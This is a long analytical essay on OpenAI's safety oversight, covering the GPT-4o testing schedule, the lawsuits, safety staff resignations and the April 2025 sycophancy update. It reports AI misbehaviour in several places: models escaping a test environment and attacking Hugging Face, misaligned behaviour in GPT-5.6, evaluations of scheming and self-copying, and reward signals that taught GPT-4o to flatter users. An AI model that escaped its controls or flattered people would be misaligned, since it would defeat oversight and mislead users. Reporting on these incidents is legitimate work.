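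Murati's "no" also requires caution, because she could testify that Altman and Kwon had told her different things but could only infer that Altman was lying. He could have misunderstood a lawyer or spoken to a different one. Someone might even have honestly believed that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, because the companies had tied reviews to capability thresholds, and a cheaper version of a model that the board had already examined might not have crossed a new one. There is no evidence that Altman or anyone in the legal department made this argument. If they had, Kwon was the obvious person to confirm it, and by Murati's account he did not.

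### Altman's answers and the witnesses' interests

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning a charity's mission in order to make money. He asked for OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion in damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. His own AI company, xAI, competes with OpenAI. OpenAI said in its defence that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawyers decided which former employees to call and what to ask them, and they were looking for evidence that Altman could not be trusted, though Musk's motives do not make the testimony false.

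Several witnesses had a stake of some kind. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury heard from Toner and McCauley, who had voted to fire Altman and so had reason to show that they had been right. McCauley said in her deposition that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

Musk's side also called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dissolved her team in 2024. She said that during her time there OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products need enormous computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied, though she did not think OpenAI necessarily needed it to achieve its mission. This testimony was mostly about the company's direction, not any one release,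 but her concern about changes to the board of directors bears on the safety board. Toner and McCauley, the directors who had found out about India and the unapproved features, left after Altman's return, and Campbell worried that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience".

Murati is the hardest witness to dismiss as an enemy of Altman. She now runs her own AI company, but in November 2023 she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify his firing more fully. She told the court that she had feared OpenAI would fall apart. She criticized the way he managed people and said she was troubled by Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The conversation about the legal department fits that description. Her complaint was that a colleague had misled her, and nothing reported from her deposition suggests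 that she thought GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous.

(Even sworn testimony can reach the public in a garbled form. Khaleej Times has Murati accusing Altman of "creating chaos" among the executives, while Bloomberg Government has her saying it of Musk. Khaleej Times is almost certainly right, given the rest of her evidence.)

Altman has mostly answered in general terms. When Musk's lawyers confronted him on the witness stand with the testimony of Murati, Toner and others, he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He told The New Yorker that he disputed some of the events it described and did not recall others. These statements do little to establish what he told the directors about three features of GPT-4, or what he told Murati about the lawyers. A verdict would not help much either, because the trial was about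 whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and a jury could decide that either way without forming a view on who reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that neither of two collections of documents they had obtained contained a "smoking gun". One was some 70 pages of memos about Altman and Brockman, compiled in the autumn of 2023 by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. The other was a set of notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Each described a long series of smaller deceptions, including some about safety requirements. The article also reports that when word of Altman's plan for a vast chip-making venture came out in February 2024, he assured employees at a meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who co-led one of those teams, sent him a message urging him not to suggest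 falsely that they had approved it. Leike's complaint that Altman had implied safety staff had consented when they had not is close to Toner's, although it concerned a chip venture rather than a product launch.

### What the safety board could enforce

A former OpenAI researcher told The New Yorker that Altman tended to set up structures that constrained him "on paper" and later get around them. The three episodes only partly support this. Microsoft bypassed the safety board in India, apparently against OpenAI's advice. In late 2022 Altman seems to have misdescribed what the board had approved, intentionally or not, but there is no evidence that OpenAI then released the two features in defiance of the board. In 2023, if Murati's account is right, Altman said a model was exempt from the board's review, but Murati, his chief technology officer, checked, and the model went to the board.

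But it held because of Murati, who was senior enough to go directly to the company's top lawyer and to send a model for review when Altman had said it was unnecessary. A tester or policy researcher who doubted Altman's word would have found either much harder. Toner could demand the approval documents because she was a director. McCauley learned about India only because an employee took the risk of telling her. The safety board seems to have had no dependable way of its own to learn that someone was about to bypass it, or to make sure that the directors heard when someone had.

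This evidence doesn't show that the board was useless. People tell reporters and lawyers about the reviews that went wrong, and some of the several reviews Microsoft mentioned may have led to real changes. GPT-4 did go through the board at some point, despite the test in India.

But getting a review done is a smaller achievement than changing a launch. Showing that the board changed one would require an example of a model released later, or with fewer features, because of what the board found. The two unapproved features of GPT-4 come closest. Murati got her review of GPT-4 Turbo, but there is no public evidence that it altered the model or its release date.

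## Was safety testing of GPT-4o cut short in 2024?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fit its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. Lawyers suing OpenAI now allege that Altman personally overruled his safety team and cut months of testing to a week. There is good evidence that the tests were rushed, but much less evidence that Altman overruled anyone or that OpenAI had ever planned months of testing.

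### Why the tests took place in one week

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which it had published in 2023. The framework then covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own, for example by copying itself to another computer. Staff rated the model in each category, and its overall rating was the worst of the four.

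Google planned to show new AI products at its developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI knew this and scheduled its own launch for the day before, according to *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), a Fortune article that relies on anonymous current and former employees. OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

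That reply is hard to reconcile with what an unnamed representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the Post. In the newspaper's report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, he said he had realised by April that time would be tight and had spoken to company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

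The team began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch. It arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results. The representative said the aim was to have "all systems go the moment we have the model".

The testers therefore had only the time between the model's completion and a fixed launch date, so a week's delay in finishing the model would leave them one week less for testing.

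The fallback plan was to release an earlier version in May if the test results were bad, but it did not include delaying the launch. The plan was a real safeguard if the earlier version was safe enough to release. That depends on how thoroughly the team had tested it, which the Post did not report.

OpenAI also invited employees to a launch party before this round of tests began. One of the Post's sources was indignant that the company had planned a celebration before knowing whether the model was safe. But the invitations show little more than that the leaders expected to launch something in May. They had a second version in reserve, so they could expect a launch whatever the tests found.

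### Did staff ask OpenAI to delay the launch?

Three anonymous people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one said. Employees had complained about the compressed schedule at the time, and many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. They still expected GPT-4o to pass. Their complaint appears to have been about the process, since the Post did not report that any of them thought the model was dangerous or wanted OpenAI to withhold it.

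A source told Fortune that safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, and she said the launch date could not change. With the date fixed, their request amounted to advising a delay, which is closer to a release objection, even if the testers only wanted to finish their work. According to the source, the teams had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the date. (The Post reported one week, probably because its source started counting from a different day.)

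Only this source is known to have described the request. The same person said Murati had sometimes delayed earlier models when safety teams asked for more time, even though commercial teams objected. Someone who only wanted to make OpenAI look reckless would have had little reason to add that. If this is true, safety staff had delayed launches before, but Fortune did not name the models.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The preparedness representative said a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". But Fortune's source said staff had not entirely finished or verified the tests by launch day and had only a preliminary assessment that GPT-4o was safe. Both accounts could be right if the team ran every test during the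 week but was still checking the data afterwards.

Staff complained before the launch, and Murati knew of their concern if Fortune's source is right, but the complaints did not delay it. OpenAI did hold back some multimedia features at first, which Held said was to continue safety work, but none of the Post's sources linked that decision to the complaints about the schedule. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that confusing announcements had led many users to expect the new voice feature immediately, but this does not show that the company ever planned to release it in May.

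### What OpenAI later published about the tests

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its fullest account of the testing, came out on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. It reports that more than 100 outside red teamers tested versions of the model from early March until late June. A week after the launch, OpenAI had put the number at more than 70. Some outsiders therefore started about two months before the launch, and "one week of testing" describes only the final tests for catastrophic risk.

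Much of the outside testing focused on voice. The first ten testers could only have single exchanges with an early version of the model. Later groups could also test images and longer conversations, and the last group used the voice feature on an iPhone, as a customer would.

The voice tests almost certainly led to changes in the product, given how closely the fixes match the problems. In rare cases the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then trained it to use only a few preset voices and added a filter that cuts off any other voice. It also trained the model to refuse requests to guess traits such as a speaker's intelligence from their voice, and to hedge when asked about an accent. An early version scored 60 percent on a test of such questions, and the released version scored 84 percent. These changes are better evidence of influence than anything known about the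 tests for catastrophic risk, though they concern a feature that most users received later.

The results of the catastrophic-risk tests matched the staff's expectation that the model would pass. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 hacking puzzles and allowed it ten attempts at each. It solved 19 percent at high-school level, none at college level and 1 percent at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, though it completed some of the steps. For biological weapons, OpenAI compared how well experts and novices answered relevant questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, and with a version of the model trained not to refuse. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of "low" in all these categories and "borderline medium" for persuasion.

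Rushed testing matters less when a model does so badly at the dangerous tasks. A few more weeks might have raised GPT-4o's hacking scores, because testers often get more out of a model as they learn how to prompt it, but the model was far from professional skill. Persuasion was the category where a mistake could most easily have changed the rating.

Two outside research groups also tested GPT-4o, but only after OpenAI had released the text version. METR tested it on 86 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and other areas, and found it was not significantly better than GPT-4 at acting on its own. Apollo Research thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its overseers with catastrophic results.

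### The persuasion finding

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that tests run after GPT-4o's launch had found that the model exceeded OpenAI's limit for persuasion. Kahn and colleagues wrote that several sources had independently confirmed aspects of the Journal's account, but attributed the details of this finding to one person. That person said a safety researcher had told colleagues the model might deserve a "high" rating. Under OpenAI's rules, a "high" rating before the launch would have blocked the release until safeguards lowered the rating to "medium".

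OpenAI did not deny that later tests had produced higher ratings, but said these came from a methodological flaw and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It stood by its "medium" rating.

The published tests suggest that GPT-4o was far from extraordinarily persuasive. OpenAI had people read articles written by GPT-4o, or talk with it as a chatbot, and measured how much their opinions on political topics changed. It then compared the results with those for articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, which OpenAI said put it marginally into "medium".

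Voice received a "low" rating in a separate study of more than 3,800 people. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as clips recorded by humans, and its conversations shifted them 65 percent as much as conversations with humans. Almost no effect remained a week later. OpenAI had registered its thresholds in advance, so it could not change them after seeing the results.

GPT-4o had only just reached "medium", so a jump to "high" would be surprising, and a flawed test is a plausible explanation. But OpenAI's reply, as Fortune reported it, did not identify the flaw. OpenAI also did not mention the higher ratings in the system card's section on persuasion, which was the obvious place to explain why it had rejected them if it had them by August. The team's earlier tests, carried out in nine days, could have been flawed too. OpenAI also told Fortune that hundreds of millions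 of people had used GPT-4o safely. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because people seldom have any reason to report a false belief that a chatbot has talked them into.

The researcher's finding came after the launch, so it could not have affected the decision. If it had come earlier, OpenAI would have had to determine which tests were right before releasing the model, and more time might have allowed that.

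Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework covers. The same finding about a later model would no longer block its release under the framework.

### Did testers get more time afterwards?

On 21 May 2024, soon after the launch, OpenAI wrote that its practices would need to evolve to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". It made this commitment seven weeks before the Post's article, so press coverage of the rushed tests did not prompt it. The employees' complaints may have prompted it, as may Jan Leike's recent resignation and public criticism of OpenAI's safety culture. When the Post asked about the rush in July, Held repeated the commitment. The preparedness representative said that after the launch the team had agreed, "Let's not do it again."

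OpenAI's next big launch came in September 2024, when it released early versions of o1, a model that was better at reasoning through mathematics and logic problems. Fortune's source said Altman had wanted to release it almost as soon as training ended, mainly to impress investors, and had pushed ahead although many of Murati's teams thought it was not ready. Some employees thought its performance was too inconsistent, and some thought it was not safe enough to release. No one is known to have objected this clearly to the release of GPT-4o.

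However, safety was only part of the objection to o1, and Fortune's report does not cover how the model behaved in tests. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said the release had shown rigorous evaluation and that the company had delivered o1 safely. The report still suggests that OpenAI may not have kept the promise it had made four months earlier.

In April 2025, the Financial Times published the most direct evidence on testing time. Eight employees and outside testers told the newspaper they had "just days" to evaluate new models, rather than the usual several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article. Testing had also become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time for reducing risks, according to the summary of the report in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety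 testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week with o3, o1's successor. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasted this with the six months OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests.

Automation suits some tests but not others. A computer can run thousands of hacking puzzles overnight, but an experiment that measures whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack requires recruiting and questioning people, which takes time. Staff could also have used any time saved by automation to interpret the results instead of finishing sooner.

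Comparing months with days also makes the decline look more recent than it was. GPT-4 had an unusually long wait before release, and GPT-4o's final tests had already taken only about a week in 2024. The Financial Times report is therefore weak evidence that testing got much worse between GPT-4o and o3. But its eight sources, including outsiders, are stronger evidence than Fortune's one or two, and if they are right, OpenAI had not given testers the extra time it promised.

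OpenAI's April 2025 framework also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the document. Testers who fine-tune a model may find dangerous abilities that its refusals would otherwise mask, but the work takes time, so dropping the requirement makes a short schedule easier to meet.

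In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying a major model, Astra, because of concern that hackers could use it to overwhelm human defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By OpenAI's account, it changed the launch date because of a safety risk, whereas in May 2024 the launch date had determined how long testers got. It is less clear how many days testers now get with a finished model. A company can postpone a launch for months and still give its testers the final version only a week before release, because engineers often spend most of a delay changing the model.

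### The lawsuits

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the April suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, deepened his despair and failed to direct him to real help. They also allege that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

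The family's lawyers alleged in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, that it compressed months of planned evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming.

Much of this comes from press reports. The lawyers used the Post's quotations about the party and the "squeezed" schedule but left out the representative's statement that the week was long enough and the report that employees expected the model to pass. They also put "dismayed" and "vaunted new preparedness protocol" in quotation marks as though employees had said them, when the Post's reporters wrote those words.

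The more serious claims go beyond the news reports. Neither the Post nor Fortune reported that OpenAI had planned months of tests for GPT-4o or had a later launch date. Fortune's source said it was Murati who refused to move the date. Altman may have made the decision and left her to defend it, but the lawyers identified no witness or document that shows this. If OpenAI had a later date, the schedule could come out in the lawsuit.

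Even if all these allegations are true, longer testing for catastrophic risks might not have helped Adam. Those tests measured the model's abilities in hacking, weapons, persuasion and acting independently, not how it responded to a teenager in distress.

The lawyers also make a more relevant argument, based on OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5. It reports that GPT-4o handled self-harm prompts perfectly in single-question tests but only 73.5 percent of the time in longer conversations. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. If so, the problem was the design of the tests, and another month of the same tests would have given the same perfect score. The lawyers probably infer too much, since most of the outside red teamers held longer conversations and self-harm was among their topics. But those testers were exploring the model, mostly its voice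 feature, which is a less reliable way to find a problem than systematic measurement.

In June 2026, lawyers in another case repeated the accusation that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and cut months of testing to one week (*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026)). They also quoted the employee who had complained to the Post about the party. The similarity to the Raine complaint suggests that both sets of lawyers used the same material, so the second lawsuit does little to corroborate the accusation.

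The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users about the product's dangers. A court could rule on that claim without deciding how long OpenAI should have tested GPT-4o. The allegation about Altman would need better evidence, such as a message from spring 2024 in which he refused the testers more time.

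## Did resignations by safety researchers change any release?

There is no public evidence that a safety researcher's resignation has ever changed the release of an AI product. Since 2024, several researchers have left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings, which led OpenAI to drop the contract terms that had kept its former employees quiet. Most of those who left objected to how the companies used their resources, to the culture, or to the race to build ever more powerful AI, and were not trying to stop a launch.

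### What the departing researchers objected to

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI followed a long disagreement with the company's leaders and was not a protest against a release. He co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems far more capable than people. On 17 May 2024, four days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, he explained his departure, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He did not say that OpenAI should have held GPT-4o back, and the disagreement he described began before the launch.

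Leike also complained about his team's resources, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker later reported that the team received only 1 or 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. More computing power would have helped the team's research, but reviewing products was not its job, so GPT-4o would probably have launched anyway. Ilya Sutskever, the other co-leader, resigned the same week without complaining publicly. He said he was confident that OpenAI would safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

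Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He objected to how OpenAI might handle a system it had not yet built. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

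William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher who left OpenAI in February 2024, told a US Senate subcommittee that September that he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He also said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, a complaint about its general process rather than a particular release.

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He left partly because of limits on what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its staff to other teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, left soon afterwards. She told colleagues that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her and that she "can't see a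 place for me to continue doing this kind of work" inside the company. Neither resigned over a particular launch.

The two best-known departures from Anthropic were even less about products. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left in February 2026, wrote about crises in the world beyond AI and constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned that September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, rather than on the safety staff. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were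 under, but he did not call it fake.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He argued that releasing systems and then improving their safeguards was bound to produce failures, which would grow as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear power plants do. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's criticism applies to every launch he worked on, but the published accounts of his essay do not mention any launch that he had advised OpenAI to stop.

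The closest case to a resignation over a release is that of Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI in February 2026 because it was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", and she doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises to label advertisements and not let them influence answers. OpenAI was already rolling out the advertisements when she made her objection public. It is not known whether she had argued against them inside the company, and no public evidence suggests that OpenAI changed the feature because she left.

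### Exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all the equity they had earned, often worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

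Journalists revealed these terms in May 2024, the week Leike resigned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them. This would probably have taken longer without the departures, because people who had left made the terms known. The change also affects the evidence about launches, since former employees could now describe what they had seen without risking their equity.

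In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Saunders were among them, and six others withheld their names. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They did not ask for the power to block a release, so even if companies had granted every request, executives could still have launched a product that employees considered dangerous.

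OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. It had announced the committee, which would advise on critical safety decisions, on 28 May, 11 days after Leike's criticism. The timing suggests a response to the departures, but OpenAI announced in the same post that it had begun training its next major model, which might have been reason enough to create the committee. Altman was one of the committee's first members and left it that September.

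In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders also wrote to Scott Wiener, a California state senator, that OpenAI's complaints about his AI safety bill "do not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed that bill, but a later one by Wiener became law in 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers. Many other people campaigned for such a law, so the former employees deserve at most part of the credit.

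### Looking for an altered launch

Some changes at OpenAI and Anthropic came soon after a resignation. Four days after Leike's criticism, OpenAI promised more time for safety testing, but the promise did not change a launch by itself.

OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026, after several safety leaders left in July. The company said it was slowing down because its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. These are strong reasons for a delay, and there is no public evidence that any of the people who left had objected to Astra.

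OpenAI then cancelled a planned Astra launch in the week Robinson published his essay. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model had failed the company's own safety tests, which explains the cancellation without Robinson's resignation. He might have argued for a delay while he still worked there, but any influence he had then came from his work as an employee, not from resigning.

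A change came even sooner after Coxon's resignation. Paul Christiano joined the safety committee of OpenAI's board the day after Coxon posted his warning, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻. Companies rarely find and appoint a director overnight, so OpenAI had almost certainly planned the appointment already. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some of their evaluations that summer, before Coxon resigned.

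None of these episodes meets the conditions for saying that a concern changed a launch, usually because the person who left had not objected to that launch or because the company had a better-documented reason for changing it.

### The 2026 departures from OpenAI

Four people with responsibility for safety or ethics left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Reports on their departures say very little about why.

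Joshua Achiam led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July, he announced that he was leaving after nearly nine years. He told staff that no single incident had prompted his decision and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major lab (AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026)).

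Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues the same week that he was leaving. His department tested models for dangerous abilities, so his work was closer to launch decisions than Achiam's. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 a few days earlier and acknowledged that it showed worrying misaligned behaviour compared with previous models. Maxwell Zeff of Wired, who broke the news of the departure, did not report a link between it and the release, or any reason from Heidecke for leaving. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

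Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. In 2025 she had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on launches, but the group's leadership rotates, so she may no longer have held that position. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* gave no reason for any of the four exits. One of its sources called the wider executive departures an overdue clearing out of underperformers, but Axios did not say whether this included the safety staff.

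### Safety teams under a research executive

Heidecke's exit followed a reorganisation that put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. In a memo to staff, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff should have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

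There is a good case for involving expert testers during training. A tester who first sees a finished model a week before launch can suggest a filter or a delay, but one who joins during training can ask for different training data. That request takes less work to meet, and managers can grant it without missing a promised launch date.

Critics fear that safety staff who report to a research executive will have less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Someone whose boss must also deliver new models has a reason to keep objections mild. However, OpenAI gave responsibility for safety to Glaese, who already had a background in it as head of alignment. The Safety Advisory Group never had a veto, so the reorganisation did not remove one, but it may still have changed how strongly safety staff were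 willing to word their advice.

The reported break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team at the end of July raised the same question. That team tested models before launch, whereas Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment mostly worked on future systems or the company's mission. OpenAI disputed the Financial Times report, saying that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper had also described senior staff dividing the work by subject, so much of the dispute is about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

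The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) offered arguments for and against the split. Without a central team, no single group sees all the risks. But people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, and specialists who sit with the engineers may get problems fixed sooner. OpenAI slowed Astra only weeks after the split, so it could still hold back a model. It has not said who decided to slow Astra.

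If Chen's plan works, it will also make the influence of safety staff harder for outsiders to see, because an objection that changes a model early in training doesn't cause a missed launch date.

### Does leaving add influence or remove it?

A public resignation can reach far more people than an internal memo. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). He had left two months before his equity would have vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), which made it hard to accuse him of exaggerating for money. His resignation also encouraged people who had not resigned to speak up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI developers really believe the technology could kill everyone (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

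Publicity does not show a company which product to change, though, and its effect may fade with repetition. Robinson acknowledged in his announcement that public resignations had become something of a cliché, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*.

Each departure also leaves one fewer person to object to the next launch. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16, through "people sort of individually giving up". That drop overstates the effect on launch decisions, because many of those staff did long-term research and others still worked on the safety of current products. Seniority probably matters more than the number of staff, as it did when Mira Murati sent GPT-4 Turbo for review.

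Staying achieves little, however, if nobody has time to listen. Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for change, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He concluded that much of the pressure for safety had to come from outside. Kokotajlo thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, but regretted not leaving sooner.

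Researchers who want to change a particular launch seem better off staying if they still have access to the people deciding. Someone who resigns can no longer see the test results or ask for another week before release, and a threat to resign can be used only once.

A threat by many people to leave together is much stronger. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees helped bring Altman back by threatening to quit unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. AI companies still compete fiercely for researchers, and some observers think OpenAI's 2026 pause over Astra helped keep its researchers from leaving. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, but there is no public record of a safety team threatening to resign together over a launch.

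## Why was the April 2025 GPT-4o update released after testers doubted it?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. No other case of executives overriding doubts about a launch is as well documented, and this one became public without a resignation or a lawsuit. OpenAI described the decision on 2 May, a week after the launch. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added much of what had happened inside the company, based on interviews for the New York Times with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

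### How the model learned to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their welfare. OpenAI did not intentionally train GPT-4o to do this. By its May 2025 post, the company had released five major updates to the model, mostly to make it more helpful and improve its personality. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data, and each change looked beneficial by itself.

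During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores every answer with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal determines what the model learns. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

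An example with invented numbers shows how two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user asks whether a weak business plan is any good. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal for user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change gives approval half the weight of the main signal, the honest answer still scores higher, by 1.05 to 0.95. A second change of the same size gives the same result when tested alone. But with both changes, approval counts as much as the main signal, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.3. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, and memory and newer data would have affected answers less directly.

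OpenAI had collected the thumbs data for years, so the programmer Simon Willison was surprised that it seemed to be training on this data for the first time (Willison). But other kinds of user approval had shaped GPT-4o long before April. ChatGPT regularly shows people two answers and asks which they prefer, and OpenAI trained the model on millions of these choices. Employees called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on OpenAI's own science and reasoning tests, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers.

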